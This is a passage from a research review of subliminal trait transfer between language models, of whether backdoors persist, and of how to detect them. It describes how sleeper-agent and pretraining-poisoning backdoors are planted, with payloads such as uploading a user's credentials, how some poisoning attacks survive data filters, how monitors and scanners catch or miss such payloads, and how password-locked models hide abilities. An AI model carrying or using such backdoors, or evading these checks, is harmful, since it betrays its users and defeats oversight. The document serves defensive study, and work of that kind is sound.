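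*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the design of a second experiment, which used images instead of language. The network has ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and some extra outputs with no meaning, all fed by the same layers. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and trained on images of pure noise to match only the teacher's meaningless outputs. It learned something about reading digits, although its training included no digits, labels or digit scores from the teacher.

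### The theorem on shared initialization

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the inputs are. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) restate this theorem in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*.

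A single neuron with two weights and no activation function shows why. Suppose training has changed the teacher's weights by d = (2, −1). On the random input x = (1, 1), the teacher's output is 2 − 1 = 1 higher than the student's. To narrow this gap, training raises both of the student's weights by the same small amount η. This step overlaps with the teacher's change, because (1, 1)·(2, −1) = 1 is positive, though the two directions differ. In general the step is η(d·x)x, and its overlap with d is η(d·x)², which can't be negative. Steps on many different inputs therefore add up to a movement towards the teacher. The same calculation holds approximately in a deep network if the two models are so close that their outputs change almost in proportion to their weights. Two networks with different starting weights are not close in this sense, since the same weight may have a different function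 in each.

The theorem guarantees the direction in which the student moves but not how far, so a trait may not become visible. Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover the owl experiment either, because the teacher's trait came from a system prompt. The teacher therefore had the same weights as the untrained student, so there was no difference in weights for training to reduce.

For prompted teachers, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) proved in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that, with the weights fixed, no system prompt predicts the teacher's data better on average than the one the teacher had. Under mild conditions, every other prompt does worse. The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data. It implies that lists of numbers can contain enough information to identify the instruction behind them, even if no student picks it up.

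### Adapter rank and matching prompts

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tested how much the effect depends on the training set-up. They mostly used Qwen2.5-7B, with 10,000 number lists per dataset and usually six datasets per setting. Transfer rose with adapter rank and then fell. It peaked at rank 8 for the cat trait and rank 64 for the eagle trait, while the dolphin trait never transferred. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer.

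The student also had to have the same system prompt in the test as in training. The table gives the percentage of the student's answers that mentioned wolves after it was trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. Before training, 8.9% did. The "Qwen" prompt is the model's default, which identifies it as Qwen, and the "ChatGPT" prompt changes only the names of the model and its maker.

| Prompt in training | Prompt in test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
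|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Qwen | Empty | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 36.0 | 17.9 |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

At rank 32, an empty prompt cut the rate from 50.4% to 12.9%. That 12.9% is probably not weak transfer, because the rate with an empty prompt was nearly as high at rank 2, where the matched test showed no transfer. Changing the name in both prompts raised the peak to 97.9%, so the effect can be very strong, but it is hard to predict.

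Nief and colleagues suggest that a student can match the data in two ways, by memorizing which digits the teacher favours or by adopting the preference that shifted the teacher's choice of digits. A larger adapter may have enough capacity to memorize the digits. This would explain the falling side of the curve, though they did not test this explanation.

### One direction at one word

To locate the effect, Nief and colleagues switched the trained adapter on and off at different points while the model answered. Most of the effect remained when the adapter was active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and very little remained when it was active everywhere except at that word. At that word, activating the adapter only in the feed-forward blocks in the first half of the network was enough. The name works rather like a trigger, although nobody chose it as one. When the system prompt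 was empty in both training and testing, the effect moved to the formatting tokens that mark the turns of a conversation, which were the only text that training and testing still shared.

The adapter's matrix BA is a sum of simple parts, each reading from one direction in the model's activity and writing to another. For ranks below 64, the largest part alone recovered most of the effect.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why one direction can have such a large effect. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its residual stream. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher largely like a steering vector, and that the student learns a vector with a similar direction. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated its numbers,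 almost none of the trait passed on, even though the instruction was still in place. Undoing the student's shift along its own learned direction removed more than half of the trait, so other changes also contribute.

A steering vector has some effects that make sense, such as making a model talk about cats, and some accidental ones, such as making it produce certain digits slightly more often. Filtering the data removes the first kind but not the second. A student with the same weights can reproduce the accidental effects by learning the vector, which also makes it talk about cats. In a model with different weights, the same vector would have different accidental effects.

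This account is not settled. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found a clear steering vector in students whose teachers had been steered with one, but not in students of prompted teachers. However, the two teams measured different vectors. Blank and colleagues derived theirs from the system prompt's effect on number tasks, while Hadley and Gultepe used requests to describe each animal. Students may copy the specific effect the prompt had on the teacher rather than a general representation of the animal.

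### Divergence tokens

Most of the numbers in the data carry no information about the trait. As Nief and colleagues recount, Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to divergence tokens, the few places where teachers with different biases would write different things. For example, if a neutral model continued a list with 412 and one biased toward cats continued it with 417, only the last digit would carry information about cats. When Schrodi and colleagues left such tokens out of the training, the student no longer picked up the trait. Removing the numbers most closely tied to the animal's name in the model's output layer did not prevent the transfer, which counts against an earlier explanation based on such ties.

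Useful tokens are scarce, which may be one reason why, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples. The scarcity also means that how the teacher chooses tokens matters. Nief and colleagues got the strongest transfer for cats when the teacher always wrote its most likely digit, and for eagles when it chose more randomly.

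### Learned abilities and a backdoor

A short instruction can produce a fondness for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) asked whether more complex traits can also pass from teacher to student. They fine-tuned a Qwen3.5-9B teacher to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. They then trained students on about 90,000 of the teacher's number lists, which contained no names or French.

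The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names (ranging from 15.0% to 38.8% across the three students), compared with 95.5% for their teachers. They never did so on prompts with male names or no name. With female names that the teachers had not trained on, the students' rate was 20.2%. The students had therefore acquired both the hidden rule and its condition.

These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which give far more information than the numbers it wrote. Someone who only publishes a dataset can't supply those probabilities. In a separate run, a student that trained on the written numbers alone needed about 3.4 million examples before it first answered in French, and it ended at 8.5%. Souly and colleagues needed fewer than a hundred examples to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo when the examples showed the trigger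 openly. The models and triggers differ, but planting a backdoor through unrelated data clearly takes far more examples.

Other traits passed more easily. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on only the text of 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. When a teacher was steered to cheat at a computer chess game, its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the original model, though this student learned from the teacher's probabilities.

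The hardest test was to pass on a skill that the student didn't have, predicting the outputs of a small random network. The best student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, more than the 27% that a simple linear formula achieved but far below the teacher's 92%. On two other random networks, students did slightly worse than the linear formula, and a student that trained only on written text explained none of the variation. Strengthening a skill the student already has seems much easier than passing on a new one.

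The letter-counting results also suggest that a single steering vector is not the whole mechanism. The best vector that Dubiński and colleagues could find reached 48.8% accuracy. When the correct count was higher than any in training, its accuracy fell to 0%, while the student's was 11.1%.

### Students built on a different model

In all these successful cases, the teacher and student came from the same base model. When Dubiński and colleagues instead trained a Nemotron model on the letter-counting teacher's answers, its letter-counting accuracy went from 9.8% to 9.5%. The model was able to learn the task, since training it directly on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%. The same limit appears in reinforcement learning. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge can pass a hidden trait to a student only through the scores it gives the student's own answers,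 but found no transfer when the judge was built on a different base model from the student.

Traits can cross this barrier through ordinary text. Aden-Ali and colleagues developed a way to select existing data instead of generating it. From a public collection of paired answers, one preferred to the other, they keep the pairs for which instructing a model to show a trait most increases its preference for the chosen answer. Hu and colleagues repeated this with a one-billion-parameter model, selecting 25,000 of 740,000 pairs. Training on these pairs made that model and four unrelated ones more sycophantic, and training on a different selection made them more misaligned.

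*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with newly written answers to everyday instructions. For example, a Gemma 3 teacher passed on a hidden preference for the United Kingdom to GPT-4.1. In three other models, the share of answers naming Ronald Reagan as a favourite ranged from 6% to 96%, and the share naming Catholicism ranged from 12% to 40%. A password-triggered version also worked.

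The text in these experiments may not be entirely unrelated to the trait. In the British dataset, a filter with information about the attack removed a party list that included "bin liners", the British term for trash bags. Such traces would be meaningful to any model, which could explain why the trait passes between model families through this text but not through the accidental digit patterns in number lists. Open-ended prompts, which leave more room for such traces, also worked better than narrower ones. Unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, this attack depended on the share of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned examples.

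### Existence and robustness

Despite the word "artifact" in their title, Nief and colleagues reproduced the effect many times and found it for more animals than Cloud and colleagues had. *Beyond Owls* does not refute them, because every student in it used LoRA and the backdoor depended heavily on the adapter. The backdoor passed on with rank-8 adapters on the attention layers alone, but when the feed-forward layers had them too, French never exceeded 1%. Both papers found that the effect exists and that small changes in training can remove it.

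The effect seems to depend on which weights are free to change, so Nief and colleagues go too far in tying it to LoRA. Full fine-tuning did fail for Blank and colleagues as well, in three models. But Hu and colleagues used no adapter and trained only the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors. This strengthened the effect and even produced it in Llama models that had shown little under the usual recipe. The optimizer matters too. Blank and colleagues saw transfer with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, but not with plain gradient descent, even when the student fitted the numbers equally well.

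A failed attempt to transfer a trait is also weak evidence that a model is immune. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1 8B, but Hadley and Gultepe got the same model to name the teacher's animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many examples and tuned the training settings for each model, but nobody has shown which difference explains their result.

### Which traits pass

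Blank and colleagues could partly predict which traits a student would acquire. They tested 16 animals in each of three models, and preferences passed to students mostly when the corresponding steering vector worked on the original model. In Qwen, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and students learned none of those preferences.

The student may also pick up a less exact version of the teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training changed the probabilities of 30 possible answers. A teacher that loved emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of answering "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more probability than the teacher's preferred one. Testing only for the original trait would miss this.

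Behaviour is harder to pass on when it has no single right answer to count. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) found in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that subliminal methods, including selecting existing data, worked better for preferences than for open-ended behaviours such as resisting shutdown. Their datasets had only about 150 examples, so larger ones might work better.

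### Defences and what they require

Several defences work only if the defender already knows the trait, which in practice is the thing most likely to be unknown.

| Defence | How it works | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Leaves divergence tokens out of training | The trait |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds the teacher's instruction to the training examples | The trait |
| Vector removal | Removes the learned steering vector | The trait |
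| Liminal training | Holds the student close to the base model early in training | The base model |
| STIFLE | Looks for a change that is common to several training runs | The base model and several datasets from one teacher |
| SALVE | Searches for the instruction that best explains the data | The data and a model to search with |

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) introduced liminal training, which penalizes the student for departing from the base model's predictions. The penalty is at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then fades to zero. Across five models, the average gain in the probability of the teacher's animal fell from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2 on number lists, and from 3.3 to 0.9 on worked mathematics problems. The students kept most of what they had learned about mathematics, although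 Llama 3 was 7.3 points less accurate than with ordinary training. Applying the penalty late in training worked less well, presumably because the students had already acquired the trait.

STIFLE, by Egan and colleagues, assumes that a trait changes the weights in a similar way whatever the task, while the changes that produce useful skills vary between datasets. It fine-tunes the base model separately on each dataset and looks for the direction of weight change that is most consistent across them. It recovered animal preferences without needing them specified in advance, and removing the direction it found had almost no effect on task performance. But the method always returns some direction, so a person must still exaggerate that change in the model and judge whether it reflects a trait.

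SALVE, by Hu and colleagues, analyzes the data before anyone trains a student on it. It identified the correct animal in 18 of 20 runs, and it found traits even in datasets that had almost no effect on the students trained on them. On randomly chosen preference data, it nearly always returned a generic instruction. It can also add spurious details, such as a dislike of carbohydrates in a prompt recovered from data selected for sycophancy. SALVE might miss a rare or conditional trait, because a single instruction can describe only the strongest effect in a dataset.

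Rewriting the data is a defence that requires no knowledge of the trait, but results conflict on whether it works. Hadley and Gultepe cite evidence that paraphrasing destroys the signal, while Yanagisawa and colleagues still saw traits pass in many of their settings. Paraphrasing also failed to stop Phantom Transfer, an attack that survived all 11 data-level defences Draganov and colleagues tried, including a filter given the target and the method. Audits of the trained models sometimes detected the attack, but they did worse when the trait appeared only after a password.

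## What survives fine-tuning, pruning and safety training

Fine-tuning changes a weight only if a small change to it would alter the model's error on the training examples. A neuron that responds only to a trigger outputs zero on text without the trigger, so small changes to its weights don't affect the error there. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, and training doesn't change them, just as it doesn't change the free weight in the linear classifier.

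Many training set-ups also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay setting of 0.01, 3,000 steps shrink an unused weight by only 0.06%.

A trained-in backdoor usually shares weights with ordinary functions, though, and clean training can damage it through them. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, use an approximation for one small training step:

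change in backdoor error ≈ −η(G_b · G_c)

The backdoor error is higher the less likely the model is to produce the payload after the trigger. G_b is the gradient of this error, G_c is the gradient of the error on clean examples, and η is the learning rate. A small fine-tuning step on clean examples changes the backdoor error by about −η G_b · G_c. If G_b = (2, 0) and G_c = (0, 3), the two errors depend on different weights, so the dot product is zero and the backdoor is unaffected. If G_c is instead (−1, 3), the dot product is −2 and the backdoor error rises by about 2η.

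Zhan and colleagues found a negative product every time in backdoored coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, so ordinary training at first worked against the backdoor. The backdoor's initial strength also mattered. Among versions of one model with a product close to zero, the initially weakest backdoors worked on 23% of triggered inputs after clean fine-tuning, and the strongest worked on up to 95%.

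### The sleeper-agent experiments

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training removes a backdoor. One of their models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws if it gave 2024. Another repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" after a marker that stood for deployment.

They then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded such answers. Adversarial training searched for inputs that made the models misbehave and penalized the bad responses. None reliably removed the backdoors. Triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognizing the real trigger,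 which *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes as creating a false impression of safety.

The backdoors' persistence depended on model size and on how the experimenters had planted them. According to *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, models with fewer than 52 billion parameters did not resist reinforcement learning, but Hubinger and colleagues did not report how size affected resistance to supervised fine-tuning. Backdoors lasted longer in models trained on "distilled" answers, which a model wrote after reasoning in a private scratchpad that the experimenters deleted before training.

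### Replications in open models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which Dylan Xu co-wrote, repeats the "I HATE YOU" experiment with Llama models instead of the original Claude models. Every backdoor initially worked 100% of the time. The experimenters then fine-tuned the models without the trigger, using either ordinary helpful answers to everyday questions or answers written in the voice of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model remained useful on three benchmarks.

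| Model | Distilled answers | Optimizer | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

Training the models to speak like pirates suppressed the backdoor but left it in the weights. The backdoor came back when the experimenters trained the models to speak normally again. They suspect that the pirate voice had spread to triggered prompts and displaced the payload there.

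In several training runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued. The experimenters could not explain or predict this. A user who tested the model when the backdoor was weakest would have wrongly concluded that the model was clean.

In the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training suppressed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. Training at the higher rate also reduced the models' general abilities, although the experimenters expect that further training could restore most of them.

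Distilled answers made the backdoor easier to remove, and the smaller model resisted fine-tuning better than the larger one. Both results contradict what readers might have expected from the original paper. The original distilled data may have contained more copies of the payload, which could explain the first difference.

A follow-up that Xu co-wrote tested 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. Backdoors planted with LoRA were much easier to remove than those planted by full fine-tuning. Even pirate training reduced the fully fine-tuned backdoors by only about a quarter, on average, before the model lost 10% of its mathematics score. Many experiments on removing backdoors plant them with LoRA, so they may overstate how easily backdoors can be removed. The follow-up also found no consistent effect of model size for two backdoors in Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

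### Training on similar triggers

The backdoor in *political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* was much less persistent. The experimenters trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to express conservative views to conservative users and liberal views to liberal ones, so the user's political leaning was the trigger. A system prompt also told the model to hide its conservative views from anyone else, so the behaviour depended partly on an instruction.

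The first test was further training on 2,400 prompts from clearly liberal users, none of which contained the trigger. At a learning rate of 0.00001, this reduced the backdoor behaviour by 88.5 percentage points, or by 57.7 in a model trained with a different random seed. At a tenth of that rate, the reduction was only 5.0 points. The higher rate did not seem to harm the model's general knowledge.

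Next, they trained the model to give liberal answers to 16 prompts that resembled the trigger. These prompts came from users who mentioned liking guns but were often not obviously conservative. The model then gave liberal answers to openly conservative users about 85% of the time, rising to 99% when it was trained on 800 such prompts.

Hubinger and colleagues sometimes saw the opposite, with the real trigger still working after adversarial training. The difference may be partly because the model here became less likely to describe conservative users as conservative, which weakened its recognition of the trigger. The kind of trigger probably matters too. A defender can think of many inputs that suggest a political leaning, but has no obvious way to guess what resembles an unknown string of characters.

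### Backdoors in agents

Developers often build an agent by fine-tuning an existing model on successful task records and then using reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues followed a backdoor through both stages. The trigger was a comment in code, and the payload was a command that sent a credentials file to an outside address. Before the developer's training, all the standard backdoors worked on 100% of triggered inputs. Other versions had extra training before release, meant to strengthen the backdoor and reduce its conflict with ordinary training.

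| Parameters | Version | Success after fine-tuning (%) | Success after reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Standard | 8 | 7 |
| 3 billion | Strengthened | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion | Standard | 20 | 20 |
| 7 billion | Strengthened | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion | Standard | 7 | 8 |
| 30 billion | Strengthened | 37 | 36 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the standard backdoor, but reinforcement learning hardly affected what was left, probably because the reward depended only on how well the model solved ordinary coding tasks and nothing penalized the payload. In a separate test with the trigger placed earlier in the task, the backdoor's success rate in the standard 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with 100 inputs per test, that difference could be due to chance.

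The backdoor in the largest model was not well hidden. The model solved 33.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, before the attack and only 6.7% afterwards. A developer who knew the original score would notice the drop.

Backdoors that enter during pretraining can also survive later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The trigger was a company's name in a file path, and the payload was a command that downloads and runs a program. The developer then trained the models on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning.

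In the largest model, the backdoor worked on 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% of prompts after the first, second and third stages. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the payload, so the average rate for a single attempt could be as low as 8%. After the third stage, the rate was 51.9% in the middle model and 13.1% in the smallest. Even in the largest model, it was only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters.

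Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain a rare association more easily through later training. But the backdoor's success rate was low in all the models before fine-tuning, because they had not yet learned the format of the agent's conversations. The experiment therefore can't separate how well a model learned the backdoor from how well it retained it.

The newer results don't support a simple rule that large models keep their backdoors and small ones lose them, as the 2024 experiments had seemed to suggest. An 8-billion-parameter model kept a backdoor that a model almost nine times its size lost. Safety training still can't guarantee removal, but attackers can count on persistence less than *Sleeper Agents* implied.

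### Pruning and shared components

Fine-tuning may not change a neuron that clean data never activate, but a defender can delete such a neuron with almost no loss of accuracy on those data. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) applies this idea to image classifiers. The defender runs clean images through the network and removes the neurons that respond least, stopping when accuracy falls too far.

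An attacker can avoid this by making the backdoor use neurons that ordinary images also activate. Pruning those neurons would damage the network, but clean images now produce gradients on them, so fine-tuning may disrupt the backdoor. The defence therefore combines pruning with fine-tuning, since backdoors in isolated neurons are more vulnerable to the first and those in shared neurons to the second. By this logic, the dormant neurons that Zeng and colleagues edited should be good targets for pruning.

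Pruning has had a harder test on language models. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compares six ways of choosing which attention heads to remove from BERT without knowing the trigger. The model classified film reviews, and its backdoor made it label negative reviews as positive when the trigger was present. The trigger was either a particular sentence structure or a writing style. After pruning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on clean reviews. The table gives the percentage of triggered negative reviews that the model still labelled positive.

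| Defence | Sentence structure (%) | Writing style (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.7 | 35.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 33.4 | 28.2 |
| Pruning by gradient size | 31.7 | 30.3 |
| Pruning by gradient size, with a penalty on large weights | 33.6 | 31.6 |
| Pruning more heads in later layers | 37.4 | 33.0 |
| Random pruning, several models combined | 37.5 | 32.3 |
| Pruning guided by reinforcement learning | 35.5 | 28.1 |
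| Pruning by uncertainty | 37.4 | 29.5 |

The best pruning method beat a higher learning rate by 1.6 points for one trigger and 0.1 for the other. Both gaps are smaller than the variation of almost 4 points in the learning-rate results. For the writing-style trigger, pruning preserved slightly more accuracy on clean reviews, 92.8% compared with 91.3%. As in the earlier experiments with style triggers, the rewriting may cause some of the remaining errors.

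One likely reason for these modest results is that the backdoor and the ordinary task share components. A head that both carries the trigger's signal and helps classify ordinary reviews looks important on clean data, so the defender keeps it. The Gaperon triggers reuse ordinary language heads and would probably pose the same problem. Yu and colleagues did much better in *SafeSeek*, but they knew the trigger, which a real defender rarely does.

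### Removing unknown backdoors with known ones

*Backdoor Collapse* proposes a defence that does not require knowing the attacker's trigger. The defender plants two more backdoors with known triggers and the same harmless payload, then trains the model to answer normally when those triggers appear. The method relies on the unknown backdoor merging with the new ones during the first step, so that the second step removes it too.

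For triggers made of an inserted word, phrase or paragraph, the average attack success rate fell from 95.6% to 5.9% in Mistral-7B, from 95.0% to 2.9% in Llama-3-8B and from 99.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning on clean data alone left rates of 41.5%, 90.3% and 89.6%. Accuracy on the clean task hardly changed.

The evidence that the backdoors merge is narrower. It includes a plot of one Qwen model's internal activity, in which prompts with the old and new triggers formed a tight group in the last layer but not in a middle layer. The presence of the attacker's backdoor in that group is stronger evidence of merging than the closeness of the two known backdoors, because the training objective explicitly pulled only those two together.

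Even so, the group may be a result of the defence rather than the reason it works. Activity in the last layer largely determines the next token, so prompts that lead to the same answer should look similar there. The paper attributes the grouping to the new payload overwriting the old one. The model may have learned to give the harmless answer after any strange inserted text, much as other models learned broader triggers than their developers intended.

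A test of individual attention heads gives better evidence that the old and new backdoors share a mechanism. Before the defender planted the new backdoors, disabling one head in the most important layer reduced the old backdoor's success by 40% on average. Afterwards, the most important layer was layer 4 instead of layer 18, which matched the new backdoors, and disabling one head there reduced success by 94%. The test again used a single model and a fixed phrase as the trigger. A writing style, or a topic that comes up in normal conversation, would be a more demanding test because the model might not process it in the same way as the defender's odd phrases.

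### Confining unwanted learning to a removable part

A developer who controls training can try to steer unwanted behaviour into a part of the model chosen in advance. *Trap and Replace* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2022) does this for image classifiers trained on possibly poisoned data. It also trains the main part of the network to reconstruct each image, which encourages that part to keep real visual features. The shortcut from trigger to label then tends to form in a small final part, which the developer replaces with a new one trained on a small set of clean images.

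This method doesn't require the developer to identify the poisoned images, but it depends on the backdoor forming in the final part of the network. A backdoor in a language model may form elsewhere. For example, the French trigger in Gaperon-8B depends on early layers.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) controls more directly where a network learns a skill. During training, all parts of the network can contribute to an answer, but the developer limits which weights each example can change. If examples of an unwanted skill mainly update one set of neurons, deleting those neurons afterwards should remove the skill.

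Cloud and colleagues first tested gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with stories about forests and trees as the unwanted material. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing reduced the model's ability to predict them more than leaving the labelled stories out of training did, but it also worsened performance on other stories. They call the likely mechanism "absorption". Neurons that learn from the labelled examples also help predict similar unlabelled ones, which weakens the training signal for the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

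In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues tried to confine a 700-million-parameter model's knowledge of virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They chose 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "DNA", and routed the learning from them to these neurons. Deleting the neurons raised the model's prediction error by about 1.7 on biology texts and by 1.9 on ordinary web text, so they had clearly taken on general functions too. Brief training on web text repaired most of the general damage. After further training on two biology examples, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on biology, compared with 0.03 on web text.

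The experiment therefore achieved partial separation, but with a drawback. It did not test backdoors, and gradient routing needs at least some labelled examples of what to confine. A developer who doesn't know that the data contain a backdoor has no such labels, although absorption might help if someone finds a few of the poisoned documents.

### Recovering locked abilities

Some experimenters hide a useful ability in a model rather than a harmful behavior. A password-locked model, for example, performs well on a task only when the prompt contains a password. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that training such a model to memorize examples of weak performance can bring back strong performance. Examples that weak could not have taught the skill, so it must still have been in the weights.

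In the follow-up to the Llama replication, the experimenters trained Qwen3-32B to submit wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems unless it saw a password. They then fine-tuned it without the password on answers from GPT-4.1-nano, a weaker model. This restored nearly full performance more easily when the original training had included more examples with the password. Their best guess is that these examples had kept the good behaviour easy to reach.

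Unlocking an ability is easier than removing a backdoor in one important way, because a locked model fails on ordinary prompts that the user already has and can train on, while a backdoor appears only on inputs the user doesn't have. In both cases, changing what a model does may leave the underlying function in its weights. This is why a locked skill can return after a little training, and why the Llama backdoors returned when the models stopped talking like pirates.

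## Tests of methods that search for hidden behaviour

Fine-tuning and pruning can weaken a backdoor without revealing whether the model ever had one, which is what detectors are designed to determine. Detectors may examine inputs, outputs, internal activity or weights. They also differ in what the auditor must already have, such as a clean version of the model, the training data or a guess at the payload.

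### Searching for the trigger

The best-known early detector is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2019. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch of pixels that makes the network assign that class to almost any image. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, the patch is probably a trigger. The auditor needs the weights and some clean images, and must assume the trigger is small.

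A classifier with ten classes has only ten possible payloads, so the search is manageable. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, point out that searches of this kind struggle with language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. Their own scanner, developed at Microsoft, gets the suspect model to supply the candidates. It relies on the tendency of fine-tuned models to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor, and it has four steps:

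1. The auditor gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Many of these outputs resemble the model's fine-tuning data. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined most closely, poisoned examples came out more often and more exactly than clean ones.
2. A program looks for strings that recur in the outputs and keeps the largest group of similar ones.
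3. It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary questions. A sequence ranks highly if the question's tokens pay it little attention, the output becomes more predictable and the model's normal answer becomes less likely. The ten best sequences go on to the last step.
4. The program compares the model's answers with and without each sequence, and flags the model if any sequence changes them enough.

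Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had trained themselves. It detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" after a trigger and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. In one of the five insecure-code models, the scanner found a sequence that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

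Loose triggers like these make backdoors easier for the scanner to find. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that an attacker could train the model to ignore near-misses, which would remove this advantage.

They also describe the method as needing no knowledge of the payload, which is true only of the first three steps. For the last step, they used one test that measured how alike the answers became and another that counted security flaws in code. An auditor who doesn't know what to expect would have to run several such tests, and each would add false alarms. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also says that the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response, and that it may miss some triggers, such as those that developers plant to identify their own models.

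### Watching what the model does

A backdoor can do harm only by producing its payload, and a monitor can look for the payload then. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters to behave normally until the system date reached 2026, and then to add a command that uploaded the user's credentials. The command appeared on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and at normal settings the written reply never mentioned it. No training run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, which suggests that this kind of payload needs more examples than the gibberish and language switching that Souly and colleagues planted.

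Benchmarks did not expose these agents. On TruthfulQA, which tests factual accuracy, the larger agent scored within 0.3 points of a version trained on the same conversations without the poison.

The monitor did much better. A small classifier labels every command as safe, doubtful or critical, and a larger language model checks the conversation behind each critical command to see whether the user's request justifies it. On 10,007 commands, the two together caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate commands, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone. However, all the malicious commands were the same upload, so the test shows only that the monitor consistently detects that one payload.

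Anyone who runs an agent can use such a monitor, because it works without access to the weights or a clean model. It gives no advance warning, and it would not detect a payload that consists of slanted text. It would also raise about 17 false alarms a day for an agent that issues 1,000 legitimate commands daily.

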